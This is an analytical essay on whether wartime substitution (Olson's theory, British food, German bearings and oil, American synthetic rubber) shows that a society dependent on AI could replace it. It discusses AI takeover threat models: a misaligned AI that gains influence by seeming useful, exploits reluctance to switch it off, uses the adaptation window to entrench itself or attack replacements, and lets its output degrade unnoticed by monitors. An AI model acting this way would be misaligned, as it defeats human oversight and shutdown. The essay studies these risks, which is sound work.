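# Wartime industrial conversion and rapid substitution as evidence that a society dependent on AI could adapt

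## What wartime conversion is supposed to show about dependence on AI

Wartime industrial conversion means switching civilian factories and their workers to military production. The best-known example comes from the United States in the Second World War, when car makers stopped building cars for private buyers and made tanks, trucks and aircraft engines instead. People arguing about artificial intelligence cite this as evidence that industrial societies can replace what they lose, and make what they suddenly need, faster than their peacetime habits would suggest. They also cite the drive to build ventilators in 2020 and Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to get Covid-19 vaccines made within a year.

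Some writers on AI risk think heavy reliance on AI would make it easier for an AI system to take control from humans. The reply is that people adapt, so reliance is only a temporary weakness.

### How dependence could lower the takeover threshold

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes an AI takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. The AI in such scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The takeover threshold is the level of capability such a system would need to seize lasting control, and it is higher for a well-prepared society than for a fragile one.

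Human dependence on AI matters most when AI systems are moderately powerful. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that the classic arguments about AI risk assume that AIs could take over the world very easily and in many ways. An AI that powerful would not need people to depend on it. Without that assumption, an AI faces a real chance of failure, and whether a takeover attempt makes sense for it depends on what people could do in response.

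Suppose that AI systems run a country's electricity dispatch, hospital scheduling, payments and freight, and that officials come to suspect the systems of working towards some end of their own. The simplest response would be to switch them off, but if the old ways of running those services are gone, doing so means blackouts and empty pharmacies. Officials therefore hesitate, ask for more evidence and try partial measures. During that time, the AI can stay in operation as long as keeping it on is more bearable than shutting it off, which is easier to achieve than defeating an army or hiding its behaviour perfectly.

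In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument. He imagined AI systems that seek influence and at first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Society comes to rely on them so much that it could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Such systems would then gain more from holding influence after a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well. Christiano thought that people might see the danger coming and still not act, because reducing the dependence could itself be very expensive.

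Later writers have explained why people might not act. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* attributes this to reliance: once superintelligent systems are deep in the infrastructure, people could be "hesitant or unable" to shut them down. A government that is hesitant rather than unable could still do so if it accepted the disruption, and evidence about adaptation bears on how severe that disruption would be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, identifies several sources of unwillingness. A firm may depend on the system for revenue, and a public service may depend on it to function at all. Politically influential investors may resist a shutdown that would cost them their returns, and decision-makers who have staked their reputations on an AI project may fail to see that it has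 gone wrong. Only the dependence of services on AI for their operation resembles a wartime shortage, and factories and engineers would not remove the other sources of unwillingness.

Society's dependence on AI is also distinct from the access AI has. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into higher-stakes roles with broader permissions. They call the end point a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control as soon as misalignment or a plain malfunction sets it off. Their argument is mainly about access. An AI with authority over the switches of a power grid is dangerous even if engineers could run that grid by hand tomorrow. The record of wartime industry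 is evidence about whether people could cope after taking that authority back, not about the danger while the AI holds it.

(There is a neighbouring argument, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast with abrupt takeover, in which humans lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces their labour and judgement.)

### The reply, and why it turns on time

According to this reply, losing AI would hurt, but the harm would pass. When a society loses something it relied on, prices rise, governments set priorities, engineers find ways to do without it, and people return to older methods. The economist Mancur Olson developed much of the theory behind this view from the history of wartime shortages. If the view is right, a misaligned AI has little bargaining power, because people will be more willing to shut off a service they know they can replace within months.

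The reply appeals to adaptive capacity, which is a society's ability to keep meeting its essential needs after losing something it relied on, by reorganising people, equipment and materials. A society depends on AI, in the strict sense relevant to this dispute, when it can no longer perform an essential function adequately without AI systems. A society can be dependent in this sense and still have adaptive capacity. For example, a country might depend on AI in March, lose it in April, and by the following January have rebuilt enough of the old arrangements to manage without it, though whether that counts as a success depends on what happened in the months between.

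A society gets through if the time replacement takes (R) is shorter than the time the society can hold out in the meantime (H). If R is longer, essential needs go unmet before the replacement arrives, however good the replacement would have been. H varies enormously from one function to another. Households can go years without a new car, while an intensive care ward without electricity has hours at most. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise say that the consequences of infrastructure failures in general depend on which functions fail, for how long, and what alternatives exist.

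A fallback makes H longer. It is another way to run a function when the normal system is lost, often manual and slower, such as paper charts in a hospital or a dispatcher with a telephone. Slack makes R shorter. It means idle workers, plant or stocks that people can use without stopping other essential work. A country with millions of unemployed people and half-empty factories can expand production faster than one already at full capacity. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that dependence can make switching AI off disruptive even where it is technically possible, but add that fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions reduce the disruption. Both sides can therefore agree that a prepared society could do without AI for a time, but they still disagree about whether a society that had come to rely on AI would remain prepared.

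The comparison with past shortages is weakest when the AI is an adversary, because the time it needs to act then matters too. Trying to end a rubber shortage does not make it worse, but a misaligned AI might use the time society needs to adapt to make its own position permanent. If it could do that in three months, a society that needed nine would adapt too late. The AI might also choose when to act. Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when spare capacity is already in use elsewhere. The claim that dependence is temporary therefore answers the worry only if the dependence would end before the AI could secure its position.

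### The three cases

After the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its government stopped civilian car production, and manufacturers of all kinds switched to making weapons and military equipment. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the country off from most of its natural rubber, and a new synthetic rubber industry replaced the lost supply.

In the spring of 2020, hospitals feared running out of ventilators. General Motors and Ford worked with medical equipment makers to build them in plants that had made car parts.

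Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020. The American government backed several candidate vaccines at once and paid for production before the trials had finished. Regulators authorised the first vaccine that December.

People usually time each of these efforts from a public date, such as a declaration of war, a presidential order or the launch of a programme. Some of the research, orders, plant or training was completed before then, and this head start can completely change what a case shows. If a product took eight months from the announcement but relied on ten years of laboratory work, eight months is a poor guide to how long a society would need to solve a problem nobody had begun working on.

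### Conversion and substitution

The cases also mix conversion with substitution. Conversion means using existing factories and workers to make a new product while their usual inputs remain available. Car makers that switched to aircraft engines had a lot to learn, but they still had steel, electricity and experienced machinists. Substitution means replacing a lost input with something that does the same job. Synthetic rubber was a substitution because tyres were still needed but the material for them was no longer available.

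Losing AI would require substitution. Hospitals would still have to schedule operations and banks would still have to check payments, but without the AI that had been doing this work. Most of the famous evidence, including the tanks, the ventilators and in large part the vaccines, is about conversion. It shows that a working industrial system can change what it makes, but not whether the system can keep working after losing one of its parts. Of the well-known examples, rubber comes closest to that situation.

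Even rubber is an imperfect match, because several things could replace AI. People could do the work themselves again, or firms could bring back older software. Firms could also install a different AI system that they had reason to trust. That might be the quickest remedy, but it would fail if the fault lay in something the systems had in common, such as the way developers train them.

### How far dependence has gone by late 2026

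The available figures measure use, mostly in the United States. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article of 4 December (Lichtenberg, 2026), reports that 25.0% of American establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's latest regular survey of businesses. The share using AI is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so comparing these figures with older ones would exaggerate the rise.

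Employees report more use than employers do, though much of it is occasional. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) presents Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, in which 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or how much mental effort the job took. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports weekly use of 28% from a separate two-year study by Gallup and two partner organisations.

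Heavy reliance is rarer still. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, in which 55% of workers used AI for work less than once a month. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Eight hours is a fifth of a standard working week. Those workers would feel the loss of AI badly, and their employers would have to hire or fall behind, but a worker who gets through a fifth less is still doing the job.

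None of these numbers shows that an essential function would stop without AI, since a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts advertisements with a chatbot. The numbers can also understate dependence, because an average across all firms can hide dependence in particular functions. If a few payment processors or grid operators could not work without AI, the national share would hardly change. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of common-mode failure, in which one weakness brings down several services under similar conditions. A count of users does not show how many of them rely on the same few models.

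Employment figures are somewhat more relevant, since people who used to do a job by hand are the likeliest fallback. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number relative to the whole American workforce. By October 2026 the monthly count had dropped to about 1,200. Lichtenberg's earlier article, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, describes a "low-hire, low-fire" job market that Goldman expects to last another year. Most of the people whose work AI has affected are therefore probably still employed for now and could take some of that work back. However, the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which are less visible ways for a firm to lose its fallback.

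An organization may also have no pre-AI process to return to because it never had one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, notes in *Takeover Not Required* that designers increasingly take AI integration for granted when they build new systems and processes. An insurer that adds AI to an existing claims office can return to its old process with some difficulty, but one that planned its claims process around AI from the start has no earlier version to restore and no staff who ever ran one.

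## The case that societies replace what they lose

Even an insurer with no old claims process to restore needs only some way of paying claims. Mancur Olson based a theory of wartime shortages on this difference between what people lose and the purpose it served. He wanted to explain why countries in both world wars so often carried on after their enemies sank their food ships or wrecked their most important factories.

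### Olson's theory of substitution

Olson worked on the question as a young officer in the US Air Force. In 1962 he published an article on choosing bombing targets, and in 1963 he published a book on British food supplies, *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*. The economic historian Mark Harrison explains both works in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020).

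Destroying a factory weakens the enemy only if its army ends up with less to fight with. Olson thought this usually did not happen, because the people under attack changed how they used what they had left. Almost every good has many uses, and some matter much more than others. Wheat, for example, goes into bread, cakes and animal feed. If a country loses a fifth of its wheat, people give up the uses they care about least rather than cutting every use by a fifth. Olson therefore argued that only certain uses of a good are essential, even when the good is food, and that a rich country normally devotes a good part of its supply to other uses.

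Military planners tended to reason differently, and some of their economic models left no room for such adjustments. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, describes an industry by the fixed quantity of each input it needs per unit of output. Suppose that a tank factory needs b bearings for each tank and has enough of everything else to build N tanks. With B bearings available, its output Q is

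Q = min(N, B/b).

If the factory starts with just enough bearings and loses half of them, output halves, however much it has of everything else. A planner using this model will conclude that the loss of any input could be a knockout blow. Olson objected that the model predicts this only because it rules out substitution. Engineers can redesign the tank to use fewer bearings, which lowers b, and other firms can give up bearings they can do without, which raises B.

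It follows that the cost of losing something is the extra cost of the next best way of doing the same job. A miller who pays £100 to bring in grain by sea, and could get it by rail for £130, loses £30 when the port closes, however much the bread is worth. If the next best way costs more than the job is worth, people go without. In symbols, the loss is

min(V − C₁, C₂ − C₁),

where V is the value of the job, C₁ the cost of the old method and C₂ the cost of the next best.

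But C₂ depends on how much time people have. The railway may need a month to find the wagons, and until then the miller cannot get the grain at any price. Olson's theory is most convincing about where an economy ends up after it adjusts. Whether people can hold out until then depends on how long the adjustment takes, so the dates in his cases are as important as the outcomes.

### British food in three wars

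Britain was Olson's main example. No country relied more on international trade, yet it got through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine.

Before 1914 British farms met only 35% of the country's food needs, according to Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*. On 1 February 1917 Germany began an unrestricted submarine campaign, sinking merchant ships without warning. Its navy expected to sink up to 600,000 tons of shipping a month, which it thought would starve Britain out of the war within six months. In April, worldwide losses reached 881,000 tons. Yet average food consumption in Britain barely fell, staying above the 3,300 calories a day that officials thought a working man needed.

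The British managed this through many fairly ordinary adjustments. Importers bought more in North America and less in Australasia and the Far East, which shortened voyages. Special battalions of transport workers unloaded ships faster. Investment in new buildings dropped, which freed cargo space that timber and steel would have taken up. Millers got more flour out of each ton of grain, and the government restricted brewing. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which yield more calories per acre than grazing, and brought in a very large harvest in 1918.

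Olson gave substitution much of the credit for the campaign's failure, but the navy deserves some too. From May 1917 warships escorted merchant ships in convoys, and submarines torpedoed only 0.61% of the 16,693 ships that sailed in them. By September worldwide sinkings had fallen below 300,000 tons a month. American shipyards were also replacing lost ships, and by May 1918 new construction exceeded sinkings. Britain's total imports fell 16%, from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917, so the economy had to absorb a much smaller loss than the German navy had intended.

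Germany produced about 80% of its own food before the war but still went hungry during it. Broadberry and Vonyó attribute at most around a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the Allied blockade. Most of the fall came from a collapse in farm output, because the war effort had taken too much of what the farms needed. Britain's flexibility gave it more protection than Germany got from growing most of its food at home.

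The British lost more of their imports in the Second World War. Food imports fell from 5.5 million tons a quarter in roughly the first nine months to 2.7 million a quarter in 1942. Farmers doubled the wheat harvest, from 1.7 million tons before the war to 3.4 million in 1943, and also doubled the potato crop. Average intake fell from about 3,000 calories a day to between 2,800 and 2,900. The government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war, and Harrison notes that civilian death rates were lower in 1942 than in 1939.

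Much of the world did far worse than Britain. According to Broadberry and Harrison, 20 to 25 million civilians outside Europe died of hunger or related diseases during the war. Several countries that were more self-sufficient than Britain struggled to feed their people. Harrison argues that this was because they were poorer, and so had fewer inessential uses of food to cut, or because their markets were too poorly connected for efficient substitution. Olson's theory is mainly about rich, well-connected economies. That helps the optimists' case, since the countries adopting AI fastest are mostly rich, but it also means that a society can lack the capacity to adapt.

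### Ball bearings and oil in Germany

Ball bearings let a shaft turn with little friction, and German industry used them in engines, vehicles and many weapons. About half of the country's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt, which made it look like an ideal bombing target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* recounts that Arthur Harris, the British bomber commander, dismissed such bottlenecks as "panacea targets", though largely because he wanted to keep bombing cities.

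American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943 and lost 36 of their 200 aircraft. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), which drew on captured German records, the city's ball-bearing output in September was 35% of its level before the raid. That works out at a loss of about a third of national production. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

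The German government used the pause to appoint a commissioner with unlimited priority over workers and materials, and began dispersing the industry to other sites. The machine tools had survived better than the buildings around them. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing, and found that many machines had never needed ball bearings and could use plain bearings, in which the shaft turns inside a smooth sleeve. Substantial stocks helped cover the remaining uses. By the autumn of 1944 output was back at its old level despite further raids, and the surveyors found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

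Full replacement took about a year, and Germany could wait that long because stocks and plain bearings met essential needs in the meantime. Much of German industry also worked a single shift and owned more machinery than it used, so managers could replace damaged equipment without stopping other important work.

Some people close to events thought the bombers had stopped too soon. EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022) introduces signed answers that Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, gave the Allies in July 1945. A related page, EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), includes an answer, apparently Speer's, that lists ball bearings among the targets whose destruction could have left Germany defenceless. Speer was explaining his own side's defeat, so this is weak evidence on its own. However, a history from Fairchild Air Force Base similarly concludes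 that the industry could survive a single raid but was vulnerable to a sustained campaign.

The Allies did run a sustained campaign against synthetic oil, the fuel that Germany made in chemical plants because it had little petroleum of its own. Production fell from 310,000 tons a month when the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the repair effort was as energetic as it had been for bearings, with up to 350,000 workers. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But the bombers returned whenever it recovered, 22 times in all, and it averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Such plants were also too large and complicated to disperse. Germany had practically exhausted its fuel stocks within six months. Its army began its December offensive counting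 on captured Allied fuel, and lost many tank units when they ran out of fuel.

Olson accepted the oil campaign as a limit to his theory. He thought substitution would defeat an attack mainly where the economy was wealthy and the interruption was only partial, leaving enough for essential uses. Broadberry and Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare in Modern History*, explain why the harm from a loss may be delayed. In the first period of their two-period model, an economy maintains its fighting power by replacing missing supplies from stocks and civilian reserves. It then has less to draw on in the second period, so the same loss, repeated, does real damage. An observer who looked only at the first period would greatly overestimate the economy's robustness.

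### American rubber after early 1942

Rubber is the hardest test of the theory, because almost all of the supply was lost and there were very few alternatives. Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled the plantations that had supplied 97% of America's natural rubber. About 70% of all rubber went into tyres, for which there was no satisfactory substitute. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) argues that the synthetic rubber industry that followed, often remembered as a near-miracle, was late, expensive and only just enough.

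In 1930 an army major named Dwight Eisenhower warned that a war could cut the sea routes to Asia and proposed subsidising 400,000 acres of guayule, a shrub that yields rubber, but nothing came of it. Congress voted $45 million for a guayule programme in March 1942, but the plants take four years to mature, and farmers eventually ploughed most of them under.

Stockpiling natural rubber would have been the simplest precaution. The stockpile peaked at 634,152 long tons in April 1942, about ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use and barely half the official target. Field puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, a Texas businessman who controlled federal lending. Jones doubted that the supply would be cut off and held out for lower prices. He also refused to pay to move rubber by rail from San Francisco, so ships lost time sailing on to New York when they could have been fetching more.

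Jones also delayed synthetic rubber. Chemists knew how to make it from styrene, which firms already manufactured, and butadiene, a gas that had no existing industry because it had no other commercial use. The timeline in Field's 2025 working version of *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* begins with meetings in January 1939. In September 1940 President Roosevelt's advisers told him that plants would take 18 months to build. Jones cancelled the programme in February 1941 and accepted a smaller one that May only after another official intervened. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, construction had not begun on any butadiene plant. If builders had started when the advisers wrote to Roosevelt, and kept to the 18 months, they would have finished in March 1942, just as the imports stopped.

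The government then quickly raised its annual target, from 400,000 long tons in January 1942 to 845,000 in September. The first plant making butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, opened in early 1943, a little over a year after Pearl Harbor, but output that year was less than half of the 400,000 tons that officials had promised. The original plan had relied on petroleum, and the three largest petroleum-based plants did not start production until 1944. Simpler plants that made butadiene from alcohol filled the gap, and by June 1944 they had produced about three quarters of the total. Large farm surpluses left over from the Depression helped, as did an order that moved 60% of whiskey distilling capacity to industrial alcohol.

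Until then, Americans mostly coped by using less. Total rubber consumption fell by about half, from 781,258 long tons in 1941 to 394,442 in 1942. It recovered to 488,525 in 1943 and 710,783 in 1944, about nine tenths of the 1941 figure. In the autumn of 1942 the government imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, and by the end of the year it was rationing petrol nationwide. The country had plenty of petrol, but driving more slowly and less often saved tyres. Forecasters expected that without such measures almost all of the nation's 27 million cars and 5 million trucks would be off the road within two years. The restrictions slowed deliveries and made it harder for people to get to work, which added to absenteeism.

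These costs came on top of the slightly more than $2 billion that, by Field's estimate, the programme spent building 51 plants and running them for two years. The Manhattan Project cost as much. Field calculates that the government could have bought and stored the same quantity of natural rubber before the war for $780 million. The comparison relies on some hindsight, since a government stocking up in 1940 did not know which imports it would lose and might have had to insure against losing several. Still, rubber was an obvious candidate, and the difference in cost is large.

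Synthetic rubber never fully replaced natural rubber. Manufacturers had to blend the two for almost every product, which required up to a third more labour, and aircraft tyres needed natural rubber alone. By the end of 1944 the natural stockpile was down to 93,650 long tons, and officials forecast that an invasion of Japan would exhaust it in 1946.

Field believes that the rubber shortage probably ruled out an Allied landing in France in 1943. His calculation is rough, because it assumes that the landing required the whole increase in American rubber use between 1943 and 1944, and landing craft were also scarce. The official in charge of rubber programmes said in 1945 that a lack of rubber equipment had not delayed any military operation, but Field disputes this. By 1944 the army was taking tyres off vehicles at home and shipping them to Europe.

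The United States lost nearly all of its supply of a material it could not produce, but it kept its armies and most of its economy moving. It did this roughly as Olson's theory predicts, by giving up the less important uses at once and finding new methods later. But recovery took about two years even with a head start in the chemistry, and the country got through that period because it had ten months of stock and a huge amount of private driving to cut back. A few uses, such as aircraft tyres, have no alternative. If imports had stopped completely, or if civilians had owned far fewer cars, the same industrial effort might have come too late.

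The case of rubber counts against the conclusion some people draw from Olson that preparation is unnecessary. Harrison writes that efforts to secure supposedly essential goods in advance were often, if not always, misdirected. That may be right for food in Britain, but a larger stockpile of rubber would have been cheaper than the substitute and available on the first day.

### The argument applied to AI

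Economists still use Olson's reasoning to argue against the idea that a single economic blow can defeat a country. In October 2024, Econlib, an economics website, retold the Schweinfurt story to explain why trade sanctions achieve less than expected. Olson wrote about ships and factories, so the AI version of his argument that follows is a reconstruction.

Suppose a government has to withdraw a widely used AI system that it no longer trusts. An optimist would argue that much of what the system did would not need replacing. Firms could go a few months without generating advertisements or summarising meetings. The government could direct the remaining capacity, including older software, trusted AI systems and people who knew the work, to hospitals, payments and the electricity grid. On this view, the use of AI for trivial tasks provides a reserve, much as private cars provided a reserve of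 tyres in wartime.

The loss from withdrawing the AI would then be the difference between it and the next best method. Suppose a hospital schedules its operations with AI for $10,000 a month and could do it with clerks and a spreadsheet for $60,000. Losing the AI would cost the hospital $50,000 a month, provided that it could find the clerks. The AI looks indispensable only when compared with having no scheduling at all, which would stop the operating theatres.

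The German navy in 1917 and the American planners in 1943 both expected the loss of a vital supply to cripple their enemies, and both overestimated the damage. Officials considering whether to shut down a dangerous AI system could make the same mistake about their own country and leave the system running. A government that had worked out its next best methods in advance would hesitate less, which would raise the takeover threshold.

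The public's willingness to accept substitutes also matters. Harrison suggests in Broadberry and Harrison that attacks on an economy anger civilians, who then accept substitutes they would refuse in peacetime. People might put up with a great deal if they believed that an AI system was trying to seize power. They would probably put up with less if the evidence were ambiguous and experts disagreed about it, which is more likely to be the case when a shutdown would do the most good.

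The reconstruction has other weaknesses. It assumes that capacity can move from trivial uses to essential ones. Wheat, tyres and computing power can do that fairly easily, but someone who has spent years writing advertisements cannot take over an electricity control room. Olson's condition that the loss be partial might not hold either. If the problem lay in the way developers train AI systems generally, a government might have to withdraw most of them at once, which would be closer to losing 97% of the rubber than to losing a sixth of British imports. A hostile AI that still had access to other systems could also attack the replacements while people were bringing them into use, as the Allied air forces did at Leuna.

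Time is the largest difficulty. Germany needed about a year to restore its bearing production, and the United States needed about two to restore most of its rubber use. In both countries, stockpiles kept essential work going until then. A society that depends on AI could not stockpile next week's decisions about which power stations to run. It could keep spare computers and copies of older software, which would help, but people would have to take over any remaining work within days, and within minutes for the grid.

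## The case that dependence on AI removes what made replacement possible

Someone who thinks that dependence on AI makes a takeover easier can accept all the wartime evidence. Stockpiles gave countries time to develop replacements, but the work still required engineers, chemists and officials. A society dependent on AI would have fewer people able to do that work, weaker means of organising them, and perhaps much less time.

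### The argument in steps

Different writers have made different parts of this argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Countries that replaced what they lost in past emergencies had skilled people, working systems for coordinating them, and months or years in which to act.
2. Without any one of these preconditions, they would have failed or taken much longer.
3. Dependence on AI erodes both the skills and the coordination.
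4. A misaligned AI could deny society the time.
5. A past success is good evidence about a new emergency only if its preconditions are still in place.
6. Past successes are therefore poor evidence that a society dependent on AI could replace it.

Historians can check empirically what past countries had, although it is harder to establish how those countries would have done without it. Whether dependence erodes skills and coordination is also an empirical question, but so far researchers can observe only the early stages. The claim about time is partly conceptual, because an AI with the goal of keeping control has, by definition, a reason to hinder its replacement. Whether it could do so is an empirical question about capabilities that people can only estimate. The rule about when a past success counts as evidence is purely conceptual.

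The argument removes a reason for confidence that society would adapt, but showing that it would fail requires separate evidence. The preconditions also come in degrees. With half as many chemists, the United States would probably still have made synthetic rubber, only later. The argument therefore matters most for functions that a society can go without for only a short time.

### How people could lose influence gradually

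Skills and coordination could erode even if no AI plots against people. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's labour and thinking to run, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it.

Households influence what firms produce by spending money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and ordinary households have less influence over what firms produce. Competition makes this shift hard to resist, because a firm that keeps human managers for decisions that AI makes faster and more cheaply will lose business to firms that don't.

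Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a ruler who loses their cooperation is vulnerable. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI to run its police and administration would have much less to fear from strikes or mass resignations. People's losses of economic and political influence also reinforce each other, since those with economic power can use it to shape regulation in their favour.

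Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to overtake them. A student who thinks AI will soon do most accounting has little reason to spend years training as an accountant. The supply of skilled people can therefore start to fall before AI is good enough to replace them, and a government that noticed the shortage during an emergency could not train new accountants in time.

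A government with less influence would also find it harder to organise a response. In 1942 the American government could ban the production of private cars and redirect whiskey distilleries because firms obeyed it and the public largely put up with the result. A government that relied on a few AI companies for its revenue, and on their products for its administration, would be much less able to give them orders.

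*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and notes that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That is a big assumption, because people would still have votes for years after they began to lose jobs, and they might use them to tax or restrict AI. A gradual process also gives people time to notice it, though each year of delay would leave them with less power to reverse it.

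### A right to switch off without an alternative

Several papers from 2026 examine whether people could reverse their reliance on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority to switch off a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative. They think the practical test is whether people could take over the work again.

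*Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control, the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control. An institution has control only if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should use the off switch. If a decision would be irreversible, they must be able to prevent it.

Information may be the hardest of these to obtain. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes how an AI system can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. Monitoring tools that check only for outages will miss this decline. Nobody in 1942 had to prove that rubber shipments had stopped, but officials who suspect a fault in an AI system might spend much of their time arguing about whether anything is wrong.

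*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) proposes that an alternative be judged feasible only for a particular decision, with a stated standard of service, a given set of resources and a deadline. For example, a bank might be able to move its fraud checks to another supplier within a year, but that would not help if it had to switch off its present system on Friday. A list of other vendors, or a contract that lets the bank leave, is therefore weak evidence that it could switch.

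The law does little to make organisations keep alternatives to AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that existing rules on keeping services running cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery, but do not require anyone to be able to deliver the service without AI. The European Union's AI Act says only that developers "may" use redundancy to make systems robust.

Shelby is somewhat more optimistic about British financial regulation, which already applies to AI. Firms must state the greatest disruption each important service could tolerate and show that they would stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. This comes close to requiring each firm to work out how long it could withstand a disruption. However, a firm might pass by planning to switch to another AI system, and still have no way of working without AI.

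### Fallbacks that nobody practises

A firm's planned fallback may also not work in practice. Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI into three classes. A use is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort, and degradable if it could return to a reduced service, such as a manual process. It is irreducible if the firm has no viable fallback and would lose the service if it lost the AI.

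A use can become irreducible without anyone intending it. In one of Shelby's hypothetical examples, a financial firm answers customers with an AI assistant but keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take over. The firm will be tempted to cut those staff because they seem to have little to do. If it does, its records will still list a fallback that can no longer handle the calls. In another, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with an AI model and then scraps the rules. Shelby concludes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and that its staff must stay competent and practise regularly.

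Regular practice could be expensive. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much of the work people would have to do themselves to keep their skill constant. Let h be the share of cases they work on, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which they learn and γ the rate at which unused skill fades. In the model, people learn when they are working on a case and the AI gets it wrong, so skill is constant when φπh = γ(1 − h). Solving for h gives the smallest share that will do:

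h_min = γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget, so that φ = 10γ. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, they must work on half of all cases to keep their skill. If it fails in only 1%, they must work on 91%. A more reliable AI therefore makes the fallback harder to maintain, because the firm has to give up more of the time the AI would have saved. Under this model, if an AI failed on 1% of scans, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from it.

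That figure is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that people learn only from cases the AI would get wrong. A radiologist presumably also stays in practice by reading ordinary scans, and simulators could supply the difficult cases. But even a much lower figure would be a serious drawback for a hospital that bought the AI to save its doctors' time.

Researchers do not yet have the measurements to settle this. Some experiments have found deskilling among people who work with AI, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) identifies three gaps in earlier research on people's ability to check automated work: how much of this ability an organisation needs when an automated check fails, how long the ability lasts, and how long it takes to rebuild. Without an estimate of the rebuilding time, nobody can say whether a particular society would adapt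 soon enough.

A firm that relies on AI might not notice that it is losing skills. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that plausible output from AI leads managers to think they no longer need the skills behind it, so they hire fewer people, and the firm maintains its output but loses the ability to recover when something breaks. Rohde draws mainly on existing research about software and adds no new data. The argument relies partly on programmers still having to check what AI writes. They will have less to check as AI improves, but they will also get less practice.

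Switching off an AI system does not restore the skills people lost while relying on it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what an organisation may be left with: too few skilled staff, lost practical knowledge, and people who no longer trust their own judgement. Employees may also keep using categories and procedures designed around the old system.

The two cases in the paper give this idea little support. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down women's applications, but as Frimpong acknowledges, no independently verified account exists of how its recruiters worked afterwards. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible childcare benefit fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that it had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The affair caused lasting harm to families and brought down a government, but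 it does not show that Dutch officials had lost the ability to assess claims.

### When the lost system did the planning

AI also differs from the goods that countries replaced in wartime because losing it might reduce a society's ability to work out how to manage without it. The loss of natural rubber did not make American chemists worse at chemistry, and the raid on Schweinfurt did not affect German engineers' ability to design machines.

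Kulveit and colleagues compare AI with calculators. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided which calculations to do. AI can also decide when and how to apply the mathematics, so people may hand over the judgement along with the routine work.

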